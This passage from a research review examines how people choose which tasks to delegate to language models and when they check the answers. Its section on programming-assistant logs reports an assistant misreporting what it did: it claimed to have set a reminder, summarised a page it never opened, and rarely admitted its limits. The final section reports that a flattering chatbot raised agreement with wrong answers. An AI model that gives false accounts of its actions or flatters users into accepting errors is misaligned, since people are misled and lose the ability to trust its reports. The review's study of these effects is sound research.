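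Another participant came close to stating the checking rule. They said they were more likely to check when a wrong answer would have a greater impact, when they knew too little to judge the answer, and when the answer seemed illogical. Impact corresponds to L, and how illogical the answer seems corresponds to p. Knowledge matters because someone who knows the subject can judge an answer while reading it, with almost no extra effort.

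The weak point is judging whether an answer seems illogical. Several participants relied on intuition to decide what to check, particularly when they lacked the knowledge or the means to verify an answer properly. One checked only answers that seemed wrong or unclear. This takes no time and will catch crude mistakes, but the survey's authors define a hallucination as a false output that looks plausible, so intuition is least useful against the errors that people most need help with. The authors still recommend intuition where verification isn't feasible, but warn that it can create unwarranted confidence.

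Some participants also contradicted themselves, saying that they verified everything and then that they accepted summaries uncritically. The survey's example of a hallucination alarmed one participant, who had used ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts.

### Whether behaviour follows the stated rule

Such contradictions are a reason to be careful with self-reports, which make up nearly all of the evidence so far. A better test is to vary the stakes or the effort of checking and see whether behaviour changes.

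*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five such experiments, in which 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations didn't change how often participants accepted the AI's wrong answers. In hard mazes, where explanations saved more of the work of checking, they reduced this overreliance. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it further, and so did higher pay for correct answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a strategic choice, which depends on the effort of checking and the reward for a correct answer. These experiments are the best behavioural support for the view, although every participant did the same kind of task and none of them used a language model.

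*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), however, found that people went along with more of an AI's mistakes when more was at stake, even though they took longer over each decision. In the experiment, 52 people diagnosed a made-up disease from images of virtual creatures, with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of 40 images. Some could earn a bonus of £1.50 and read that the disease was mild. The others could earn £4.50 and read that it was life-threatening.

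The two results can be reconciled fairly easily. A person can trace a route through a maze to find out whether the AI is right, so more effort makes the check more reliable. Johnson's participants could compare the advice with little except their own uncertain reading of the image. The checking rule multiplies the stakes by the chance of catching an error, so when that chance is close to zero, raising the stakes gives people hardly any more reason to check. Deferring to an AI that is right 70% of the time may be sensible for someone who would do worse alone. Johnson's two groups also rated the task as equally important, so the difference in stakes may not have felt very large to them.

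AI advice can also make people more confident when the stakes are higher. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that, when little was at stake, just having an AI to consult nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement. In an experiment that varied the stakes, AI advice made people much more confident in both conditions, though the increase was smaller when errors were penalised.

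The evidence hardest to reconcile with this view comes from coding agents, which often ask permission before they act. Wu and colleagues found that developers were somewhat sensitive to risk. Only 21% often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files without a close look, compared with 36% for requests to use the internet or outside services. Yet of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, were less careful than others about six of the seven types. Of the developers who knew about security incidents or bad practices, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest, and a gap remained after adjusting for how much they used agents.

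These are also self-reports, but hardly flattering ones. One defence is that the developers are still acting sensibly from their own point of view, because somebody else bears most of the loss. Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with an example in which the AI succeeds at 65% of tasks and the worker at 75%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker. If the worker can't spot the AI's errors and would spend 4 units of effort doing the task by hand, delegating loses the worker 1.4 units through extra failures but saves 4, a net gain of 2.6. The employer values success at 26 units more than failure and counts only 30% of the worker's effort, so delegating loses the employer 2.6 units and saves 1.2, a net loss of 1.4.

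### Creating and deciding

For some time, the best evidence that dividing up tasks helps was a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, comparing people working with AI against whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination did worse by 0.27 standard deviations when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, and better by 0.19 when the task was to create something open-ended. That gain was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two kinds of task was.

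Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that in creative work people supply the inspiration and leave routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final one. They found that combinations did best when the person was better at the task than the AI. In one series of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. The researchers' explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to believe the AI. If so, it is risky to use a model mainly for things one knows little about, as some of Anthropic's engineers do.

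The contrast between creative and decision tasks is now mostly of historical interest. Few of the early experiments involved creative tasks, and most used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since used AI agents to review the literature on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. By October 2026 the review covered 420 papers. People with AI still did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35), although relatively few of the experiments allowed the second comparison. But AI alone now clearly outperformed people on decision tasks and roughly matched them on creative ones, and AI help benefited people mainly on decision tasks.

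Those results no longer support a simple rule of using AI to create but not to decide. Dividing the work still seems to help, since combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for further experiments, because studies that divide the work may differ from others in many ways. The finding also isn't evidence that people divide work well when left to themselves.

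### Reasons that come afterwards

People may use a model because they are tired or under pressure, and decide only later that the task was unimportant. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* classes task compartmentalization as a justification, and has a separate label for students who say "it's just for coding" to make their use seem legitimate. One student thought that relying on models was bad for people in general but compared their own reliance to using a grammar checker. Another, who normally kept models out of brainstorming, used one for it once when stressed and out of time.

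A reason given after the decision can still be a good one. A tedious plot with no consequences is sensible to delegate, whatever the student was thinking at the time. Also, 22 of the students stopped using the model for particular tasks, and the R user rebuilt a whole way of working, which someone only looking for excuses would have had little reason to do.

But they changed their behavior after failures they had noticed. The codebook also has an entry for failures that users don't notice, which don't alert them to any risk, so they take no new precautions. If errors in summaries mostly go unnoticed, people will keep thinking summaries are safe. People therefore learn least from experience about the tasks where errors are hardest to see.

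### The error rate that the rule needs

A person can weigh the stakes carefully and still misjudge what to check, because the value of checking also depends on the error rate, p. Lijo demonstrated this with an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. He told the reviewer the drafts' true error rate in one condition and a rate ten times too low in another. With the false rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment did not directly measure how people behave, but it shows that an otherwise sound rule for deciding what to check can give bad results when the assumed error rate is wrong.

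Users can't easily find out a model's true error rate. To be 95% confident that it is below the 0.85% threshold in Lijo's earlier example, a user would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. (If the error rate were 0.85%, the chance that all 352 drafts would be clean is 0.9915^352, or about 5%.) Few people will do that for one kind of task, let alone for every kind they give a model.

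The best reply is that people can make many of these decisions correctly even when their estimate of p is badly wrong. In the earlier example, the slogans weren't worth checking at any error rate, while the contract figure was worth checking at almost any. A programmer can try a model's bug fix without knowing how often such fixes work.

The reply fails for tasks with moderate stakes that take some time to check. Suppose someone has a model's summary of a long report. An error would be awkward but not disastrous, and reading the original would take an hour. Whether to read the original depends heavily on how often the model gets summaries wrong, and a wrong summary reads just as smoothly as a right one.

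## The view that people misjudge where models fail

On this view, people who don't know a model's error rate estimate it by treating the model much like a person. Someone who can solve calculus problems can nearly always add up a bill, so an employer who has seen them do calculus doesn't test their addition. The same inference can fail for a language model. If its skill at one task doesn't predict its skill at another the way a person's does, people will give it tasks it does badly and withhold tasks it does well, even if they weigh the stakes carefully.

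### The jagged frontier

A model's frontier is the boundary between the tasks it does well and the tasks it does badly. The frontier is jagged if tasks that look equally hard to a person fall on opposite sides of it. The term comes from an experiment that Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues first reported in 2023, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They randomly assigned 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

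Some of the consultants had to develop a new product and plan its launch, which involved 18 smaller tasks that suited GPT-4. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, reports in the One Useful Thing blog post *centaurs and cyborgs* that consultants with AI finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced results of 40% higher quality.

Other consultants got a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. To solve it, they had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with remarks from interviews. *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), Business Data Solutions' summary of the experiment, reports that 84.5% of consultants reached the right answer without AI, but only 60.0% and 70.6% did in the two groups with GPT-4. On balance, about one in five consultants who used GPT-4 got the case wrong but would have got it right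 without it.

GPT-4 is several generations old, so the experiment doesn't show which tasks current models fail at. It is also only indirect evidence about how people decide which tasks to give a model, because the researchers chose the task and supplied the AI. We don't know how many of the consultants would have used GPT-4 for that case on their own. But they were skilled people doing their own kind of work, and many of them didn't notice that the task was beyond GPT-4's abilities.

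### Predicting one answer from another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the beliefs behind such mistakes. Suppose a person thinks a model has a 60% chance of answering a chemistry question correctly, then sees it get a biology question wrong and lowers their estimate to 45%. The human generalization function describes this change. Its inputs are the question the person has seen, the model's answer to it and a new question, and its output is how likely the person thinks the model is to get the new question right.

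In symbols, b(x | f) is the person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, and b(x | x′, f) is their belief after seeing the model's answer to another question, x′. The change in belief is the second minus the first, which is −15 percentage points in the example.

These beliefs matter because they affect which questions people ask. A benchmark, or standard test, gives every model the same mix of questions. If p(x) is the share of the test that consists of question x, and t(x, f) is 1 when model f answers it correctly and 0 otherwise, the model's score is

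**Σ p(x) · t(x, f)**

Vafa and colleagues replace the fixed mix with h(x | f), the share of questions of each kind that people choose to give to that particular model. Its performance in use is then

**Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f)**

A better model has more 1s in this sum. But people may also ask it different questions, and if they choose badly, its performance in use can fall even though its answers have improved.

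### How a better model can make more errors in use

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. The weaker one answers every arithmetic question correctly and fails at everything else. The stronger one is just as good at arithmetic and can also do multivariable calculus, but it can't do single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first.

A user tries both. They see that the weaker model can do only arithmetic, and give it nothing else. They see the stronger model succeed at multivariable calculus and conclude that it can do all of mathematics. If the user has 100 questions of each kind (the numbers are invented), the results are:

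| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 asked, 100 right | 100 asked, 100 right |
| Single-variable calculus | None asked | 100 asked, 0 right |
| Multivariable calculus | None asked | 100 asked, 100 right |
| Share right on a test of all 300 | 33% | 67% |
| Share right in use | 100% | 67% |

The stronger model is twice as good on the test and succeeds on every task the weaker one does. But when people use them, the stronger model makes 100 errors and the weaker one makes none.

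This doesn't necessarily leave the user worse off, because they gain 100 correct answers in multivariable calculus. If each correct answer saves 10 minutes and each wrong one wastes 5, the stronger model saves the user 500 more minutes overall than the weaker one. If each wrong answer wastes 30 minutes, the user is 2,000 minutes worse off with the stronger model. Overconfidence in a better model is therefore mainly a problem where errors are damaging or hard to catch.

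Vafa and colleagues also prove that a similar reversal can happen with almost any two models, as long as the better one gets something wrong and the worse one gets something right. In the proof, someone asks the better model only a question it fails and the worse model only a question it can answer. Nobody would choose questions that way on purpose, so the proof establishes only that the reversal is possible, and whether it happens depends on how people generalise.

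### What people infer from a single answer

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments in an online survey. They took 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, covering subjects from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. The survey did not name any model, so a famous name could not influence the estimates.

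When the researchers paired questions at random, seeing the answer to one question usually didn't change what participants expected of the other. To get enough changes to study, the researchers trained a small language model called BERT to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and mostly used those pairs. The full set of judgments therefore contains far more changes than random pairs would have produced.

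BERT could predict these changes in belief with an AUC of 0.81 (guessing scores 0.5), compared with 0.60 for a prediction based only on whether the model had got the earlier question right. The test was fairly easy because the researchers had drawn its pairs from those most and least likely to change people's beliefs. BERT's predictions also suggest that people learn more from a model's failures than from its successes. Over 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

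Some of the inferences look just like those people make about each other. BERT predicted that a mistake in chemistry would change people's beliefs about a question on metabolism, but that a correct answer about a television sitcom would not affect their beliefs about arithmetic. It also predicted that a correct answer to an easy question about colours would change beliefs about a hard chemistry question only a little, and that a wrong answer would change them more. This is sensible reasoning about a person, since anyone who fails at something easy will probably fail at something hard.

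Llama-2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, sometimes answered one question correctly but failed a related one. It correctly worked out a quantity in an economics question, which made participants more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got a sum wrong. It tracked the positions of players who swapped places in a football team, then failed at an almost identical puzzle. It correctly stated what Hume thought morality was based on, but could not pick out which of two short stories described a clearly immoral act.

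### Whether larger models mislead people more

Vafa and colleagues then asked how well people's expectations fitted eight different models. If a model gets a question right, the score for that question is the person's belief b that it would. If the model gets it wrong, the score is α(1 − b), which is higher the more the person doubted it. The number α sets how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when their belief is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 means a threshold of 50% and α = 99 means a threshold of 99%. Dividing the average by the highest possible score puts every model on a scale from 0 to 1. Four of the eight scored as follows:

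| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

When the threshold rose from 50% to 99%, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, went from the best score to the worst, while Alpaca, a small model, went from worst to best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, and that when mistakes have serious consequences, these models may do worse than smaller ones on the questions people choose for them.

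These figures show a reversal, but a small one. GPT-4 leads Alpaca by 0.103 at the 50% threshold but trails it by 0.013 at 99%. The beliefs are also BERT's estimates of what people would think, not answers that people gave about each model.

The formula is another reason for caution. When α is 99, right answers hardly count, so the score is almost exactly the average doubt people have about the questions a model gets wrong. A score of about 0.38 or 0.39 means that, on average, people would give each model just over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it fails. Dividing by the highest possible score also removes any credit for failing less often.

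The results support the claim that people are no better at spotting where larger models fail, but they don't establish that people would suffer more harm from using them. For example, if a strong model is wrong on 20 questions in 100 and a weak one on 60, people might act on 62% of the strong model's wrong answers and 61% of the weak model's. The weak model would get the better score, but its users would act on about 37 errors, compared with about 12 for the strong model's users.

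### People as the template

In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues checked whether people generalise better about other people than about language models. Participants saw answers to chemistry and logic questions, some by humans and some by models, without knowing which were which. Their expectations matched the humans' later performance better than the models'. When participants were confident that the next answer would be right, human answers were right more often than model answers. The test covered only two tasks and the human answers came from 15 people, but the result is what we would expect if people reason about humans and models in the same way and that reasoning suits humans better.

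Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call it human projection when people expect whatever makes a task hard for a person to make it hard for an AI. In their laboratory experiments, participants relied heavily on human difficulty to predict ChatGPT's success on mathematics tasks, even though the two were uncorrelated on those tasks. They kept making this mistake after seeing many of ChatGPT's results, and it could lead them to use ChatGPT too much or too little. Participants overused the AI less when the experimenters made it seem less like a person, which suggests that comparing it with people was at least part of the cause.

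Projection also affects expectations about choices that have no right answer. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had 300 people make decisions about money in January 2025 and then predict what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. Accurate predictions earned a bonus. Three of the decisions give an idea of the results:

| Decision | People's average choice | Average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
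|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Rate of cooperation in a game where betrayal pays each player more | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine decisions that people both made themselves and predicted for GPT-4o, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also projected their own tastes onto GPT-4o. In the first game, participants who gave away 10 more tokens than others predicted, on average, that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 more. People with more experience of AI tools were no more accurate.

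He and colleagues later asked another 300 people to predict what other participants would choose. These people relied on their own choices to a similar degree, but their predictions were much more accurate. This approach works reasonably well for predicting other people because people are similar to each other.

He and colleagues also show mathematically that such a mistake can cause an improvement in a model to leave its users worse off. Suppose the loss from a decision is the square of its distance from the best choice, and a user who always makes the same safe choice loses 100 on average. Suppose also that examining each decision in detail would take too much effort, and that the user thinks the model's choices are half as far off as they are. If the choices are really 21 units off, the user believes they are 10.5 units off, expects a loss of about 110 from delegating, and sticks with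 the safe choice. If the developer then improves the model so that its choices are 19 units off, the user expects a loss of about 90 and delegates, but actually loses 361. A user who knew the true distances would have made the safe choice both times.

As in the calculus example, people are tempted to use a better model for tasks it still does badly. But that example is hypothetical, and He and colleagues did not test whether their participants would have delegated.

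### Expecting one general ability

However, people don't treat AI exactly as they treat another person. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 participants answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on the history of art, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated how many questions they had got right, and how many either another person or an AI had got right. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate as the people on each topic.

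Participants who never learned the actual scores thought another person would beat them by 0.8 points out of 12 and an AI would beat them by 3.0. Those who saw the actual scores after every set changed their estimates quickly at first and then slowly, and at the end they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person.

Participants also expected the AI's abilities to be more closely related than a person's. They noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others, but greatly overestimated how closely its scores on different topics were related. When a weak AI did worse overall than they had expected, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including two on which they had been underestimating it. After 16 sets, their estimates for each topic were still too close to the AI's overall average.

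In these experiments, people expected AI to perform more evenly than a person would, so the claim that they simply apply their expectations of other people to AI needs some revision. The practical danger is much the same, because someone who expects even performance will trust a model too much where it is weak and too little where it is strong.

This is hard to reconcile with how rarely people changed their beliefs in the survey by Vafa and colleagues. If people think of AI as having a single general ability, an answer on one subject should affect what they expect on every other. The amount of evidence may explain the difference. One answer is weak evidence of general ability, whereas a score out of 12 is much stronger evidence, and Kelly's participants saw up to 16 such scores. Kelly's participants also judged systems from before most people had used a chatbot much, and people may have since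 learned to expect uneven results.

### Good judgement without a map

People could also sort tasks badly because they have no way of knowing which ones a model does well, even if they make no mistaken assumptions about how models resemble humans. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) works out the consequences in an economic model.

He compares an AI's abilities to a bridge. Its pylons are tasks on which the AI is reliably correct, and the spans between them are tasks on which it fills in an answer from its nearest successes. Longer spans are less safe in the middle. Suppose half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the journey on long spans and 20% on short ones, so the length of the span they are on, averaged over the journey, is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 metres. If they consider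 anything over 6 metres too dangerous, they will wrongly conclude from the 5-metre average that the bridge is safe.

The full model places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together, and scatters the pylons along it at random. If there are λ pylons per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ, but the average task falls in a gap of length 2/λ because long gaps contain more tasks. The expected squared error in a gap of length X is X/6, so the expected error on a typical task is 1/(3λ). Let q be the largest expected error at which using the AI is no worse than doing without it. Someone who cannot tell which tasks lie in long gaps should then use the AI only if

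**1/(3λ) ≤ q**

This threshold is Gans's main result for users who can't tell where the AI is reliable. Users who can see the expected error on each task do better by using the AI only where that error is below q. Suppose the average error is 25% above q. On a scale where a perfect answer is worth 1 and not using the AI is worth 0, using it for everything loses 0.25 per task. By Gans's formula, someone who could see the expected error on each task would gain about 0.28 per task from the same AI.

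Improving the AI reduces errors but leaves them uneven. Doubling the number of pylons halves the average gap, but the typical task still falls in a gap twice as long as the average. Gans suggests this is one reason surprising failures continue as benchmark scores rise.

The conclusion depends on how a benchmark picks its questions. The average gap misleads only if the test gives short and long gaps equal weight, and a test made up of the tasks users bring would give the right average. Gans also assumes that tasks arrive at random, whereas people with a reliance strategy choose which tasks to give the AI. Gans's model is still useful for separating two problems. A person may be wrong about where an AI fails, or may know that it fails somewhere but not where. In the second case, refusing to use the AI can be reasonable, even though the person loses much of its value.

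### Whether failures at easy tasks put people off

If people judge a model as they would a person, a mistake on an easy task should count against it more than one on a hard task. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected this, partly because earlier experiments had found the same pattern in people's estimates of accuracy. They tested whether it also appeared in how much people would pay to use a tool.

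The 577 participants, all American adults, first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams of boxes and arrows. The simplest had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and a branch. The researchers decided in advance how many attempts would fail (one, three or five) and whether the failures would be on the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

Participants then saw new diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool produce each one from a prompt they wrote. Each success earned 50 cents. The computer drew a random price for each diagram, and participants paid that price and used the tool only if their bid was at least as high. This rule makes it best to bid exactly what the chance is worth, so the bids measure reliance with real money.

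Participants bid less after seeing more errors, with averages of 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. But they bid about the same whether the errors were on easy diagrams (an average of 23 cents) or hard ones (25 cents), and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.161).

Bids also fell only slightly as the error rate rose. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Their bids would have fallen by 20 cents from one error to five, but the actual bids fell by 6. After one error in ten, participants bid far less than the tool's record seemed to justify. This isn't clear evidence of underreliance, because they may have disliked the risk or doubted their own prompts.

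Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a jagged frontier in this setting, but someone who doesn't mind it may still misjudge where the tool fails. Their main tests compared average bids over all the new diagrams. Someone who learned that the tool failed only on simple diagrams should have bid more for complex ones and less for simple ones, which could have left the average unchanged. Someone who learned nothing about the pattern could have produced the same average. These tests therefore don't show whether participants knew where the tool would fail.

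The result is compatible with no difference, or with one about as large as the effect of two extra errors. Errors on easy diagrams also lowered participants' answers to a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be more than errors on hard diagrams did (p = 0.036), so beliefs may have changed without much effect on bids. In an exploratory analysis, participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI did bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. People who follow the subject may already expect AI to fail at simple things.

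One diagram task is also a narrow test of the claim that models' abilities are uneven across law, arithmetic and personal advice, because all of the diagrams called for the same skill and difficulty meant little more than the number of boxes and arrows. A tool that fails with three boxes and succeeds with seven is odd, but less odd than a model that can explain Hume and can't recognise a crime.

Anthis and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing alignment from clarity. Alignment is how closely a tool's strengths and weaknesses match what the user expected beforehand. Clarity is how certain the user is about what they are. People use a calculator without hesitation, even though its abilities are very unlike a person's, because they expect it to be very good at arithmetic and unable to hold a conversation. Alignment makes clarity easier to reach, since a user whose expectations are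 right needs fewer examples. But a user can also reach clarity through long experience, or because the pattern is obvious.

In the diagram experiment, the errors on easy tasks were unexpected, but their pattern was about as easy to see as the pattern of errors on hard tasks. Participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, or in reverse order, and then a summary of the results. In Dreyfuss and Raux's tasks, ChatGPT's successes bore no relation to how hard the tasks were for humans, so participants had no simple rule to replace the one they started with. That may be why they kept making the same mistake. Anthis and colleagues predict that errors with no visible pattern would reduce reliance more than errors with a strange but obvious pattern, but they have not yet tested this.

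### When people learn from a failure

Conversation logs offer some evidence on clarity. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2026), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, searched 11,429 conversations about the programming language Python for requests that the assistant could not possibly carry out. The conversations came from the WildChat collection, recorded in 2023 and 2024, and its version of ChatGPT could not browse the web, run code, open files or remember earlier conversations. A language model picked out likely cases, the researchers read them, and 450 conversations contained at least one such request:

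| What the user seemed to expect | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Reading a web page or other online source | 221 |
| Working out a calculation like a calculator | 85 |
| Running code | 84 |
| Producing an image, sound or other non-text output | 62 |
| Remembering an earlier conversation | 8 |
| Doing something on the user's own computer | 7 |
| Knowing about the latest software | 6 |
| Clearing the conversation on command | 5 |

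Many of these abilities are now standard in chatbots, so the list is out of date, but the mistakes still suggest where people's expectations come from. Users seem to expect some things because a human assistant could do them, such as reading a linked page, running a program and remembering yesterday's work, and others because a computer could, such as doing exact arithmetic and responding to a "clear" command. This fits the finding by Kelly and colleagues that people don't think of AI as just another person.

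Some users may only have been testing the assistant, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, and conversation logs can't show what users believed. They do show how the assistant responded, and its responses often hid the failure. When one user asked it to read a page of documentation, it listed "key points" that described a different method. When another asked for a reminder to make a phone call, it replied that it had set one. A third user asked for the temperature of the Earth, was told about 0.6 kelvin, which is close to absolute zero, and moved on to the next problem without comment. By a rough count, the assistant said it lacked an ability in only about a quarter of the conversations about web pages or calculations, and in 36% of those about running code.

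People were most likely to repeat mistaken requests when the failure was hard to notice. O'Brien and colleagues used internet addresses as a rough way to identify users, and found that 18% of those who asked the assistant to read something online did so in more than one conversation, compared with 10% for running code and 9% for calculations. Nobody asked for an image or other non-text output in more than one conversation. Someone who asks for a picture and gets text knows at once that the request has failed, while someone who asks for a summary of a web page may get a convincing summary of a page the assistant never opened. O'Brien and colleagues also offer a less encouraging explanation, that people whose requests failed so plainly may have stopped using the assistant.

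## The view that the person and the wording of the answer matter more than the task

A third view is that trust depends more on the user and the wording of the answer than on the task. Some people check nearly everything and others almost nothing, so a convincing summary of a web page that the assistant never opened will fool only those who don't follow the link. A fluent or friendly answer also makes people less careful, whatever they asked for. If this view is right, a rule like "use it for code but not for references" explains little of what people do.

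The logs of real conversations offer some support for this view, because topic poorly predicted whether users would question an answer, and scrutiny was concentrated in particular conversations. The survey by Wu and colleagues also offers some support, because differences between developers explained far more of the variation in how they used coding agents than the type of activity did.

### People who check everything and people who check nothing

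Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded which web pages 199 people opened while answering six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help. The researchers chose obscure questions that chatbots tend to get wrong. One asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, but many sources give Asian elephants.

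The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and its answer appeared beside each question. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. Some participants had a neutral chatbot and others had a warm one. The warm chatbot gave the same answers but added emojis, opened with "Amazing question!" and offered to explore the topic further. They could all ask the chatbot more questions, click a button to search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

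Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one website that was not an AI tool for every one of the six questions, 63 never did, and only 54 did so for some questions but not others. About 55% of participants opened such a website on any one question. If everyone had decided afresh each time with that same 55% chance, only about 7 participants would have treated all six questions alike, compared with the 145 who did.

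A statistical model of the same data gave a similar result. After adjusting for trust and the other measured factors, about 90% of the remaining variation in whether participants opened a website was between participants, and almost none was between questions. Participants checked out of habit, and were no more likely to open a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right (p = .92).

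Participants described themselves as more selective than this. When asked how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 gave answers that the researchers classed as conditional checking, such as checking when an answer sounded wrong. Some may have been selective about other kinds of checking, such as asking the chatbot a follow-up question, but others were probably describing a rule they didn't follow.

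### Trust, knowledge and passing the buck

The participants who opened websites were mostly those who trusted chatbots less. Participants rated their trust in chatbots in general on a seven-point scale. If one participant had a 50% chance of opening a website, another whose trust was one standard deviation (1.15 points) higher would have about a 6% chance. High-trust participants were more likely to ask the chatbot further questions, so some of them were checking its answers that way.

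This looks very different from Pyae's survey, which found almost no link between trust and checking. One reason may be that Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the six questions, although they treat it as an attitude that people brought with them. Anyone who had looked things up had probably just found several of the chatbot's mistakes, and would have rated chatbots lower. So checking could have reduced trust, as well as trust reducing checking.

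The strongest predictor of whether participants accepted an answer was how hard they thought the question was for a chatbot, and it has the same problem. When that rating was one standard deviation higher, the odds of agreeing with the chatbot were about a sixth as high. But participants gave the rating after choosing their own answer, and someone who had just found the chatbot to be wrong would naturally call the question hard. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that people were paying attention to what they had asked, which would count against the view.

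Participants who knew more about chatbots weren't significantly more likely to check the chatbot's answers, but they did better when it was wrong. The researchers measured this chatbot literacy by asking how familiar participants were with seven terms, including "hallucination" and "prompt". On questions the chatbot got wrong, an extra standard deviation of literacy would raise a 50% chance of answering correctly to about 60%. Yazan and colleagues suggest that literate users are better at judging what they find. That is plausible, because more literate participants were not clearly less likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answer (p = .37), so their gain may have come mainly from choosing the right alternative once they had rejected it.

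How a person usually makes decisions might also affect how they use a model. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking 810 volunteers whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. The volunteers could answer each one straight away, or first reveal ChatGPT's verdict and then its explanation. The verdict was right for six statements and wrong for four. A questionnaire measured habits such as vigilance (gathering information thoroughly before deciding) and buckpassing (leaving decisions to others).

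High buckpassers, who tend to leave decisions to others, looked at ChatGPT's verdict 33% of the time, compared with 25% for low buckpassers. High buckpassers also reported relying on it more. People who opened an explanation spent an average of 14 seconds on it. That time fell by 0.4 seconds with each point of buckpassing on a 12-point scale and rose by about 0.5 seconds with each point of vigilance, the tendency to weigh decisions carefully.

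These effects are in the direction the view predicts, but small. The three decision-making habits in the study together explained 0.6% of the variation in whether people looked at the verdict. Adding all the other stable differences between participants, and between statements, raised the figure to 47%. People may well differ a great deal, but a questionnaire about how they make decisions does little to predict which of them will turn to a model.

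Self-rated knowledge of nutrition was a better predictor of whether participants looked at the verdict. Those who called their knowledge average had 1.8 times the odds of looking of those who called it above average. This is a difference between people, but we would also expect it if people sort tasks sensibly, since someone who already knows the answer gains little from asking.

When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, participants who looked at it answered correctly 23% of the time, compared with 57% for those who didn't look. When the verdict was right, the figures were 90% and 84%. People presumably looked when they were unsure, so those who looked probably knew less to begin with. But someone who knows nothing can get half of these questions right by guessing, so a score of 23% suggests that the wrong verdicts misled people.

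### Friendly and conversational answers

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the warm chatbot did not change how often people checked, but it made them more likely to agree with wrong answers. Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance with the warm one (p = .030). Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining their decisions, and four of them saw it as a negative. The researchers conclude that warmth increases overreliance without people noticing.

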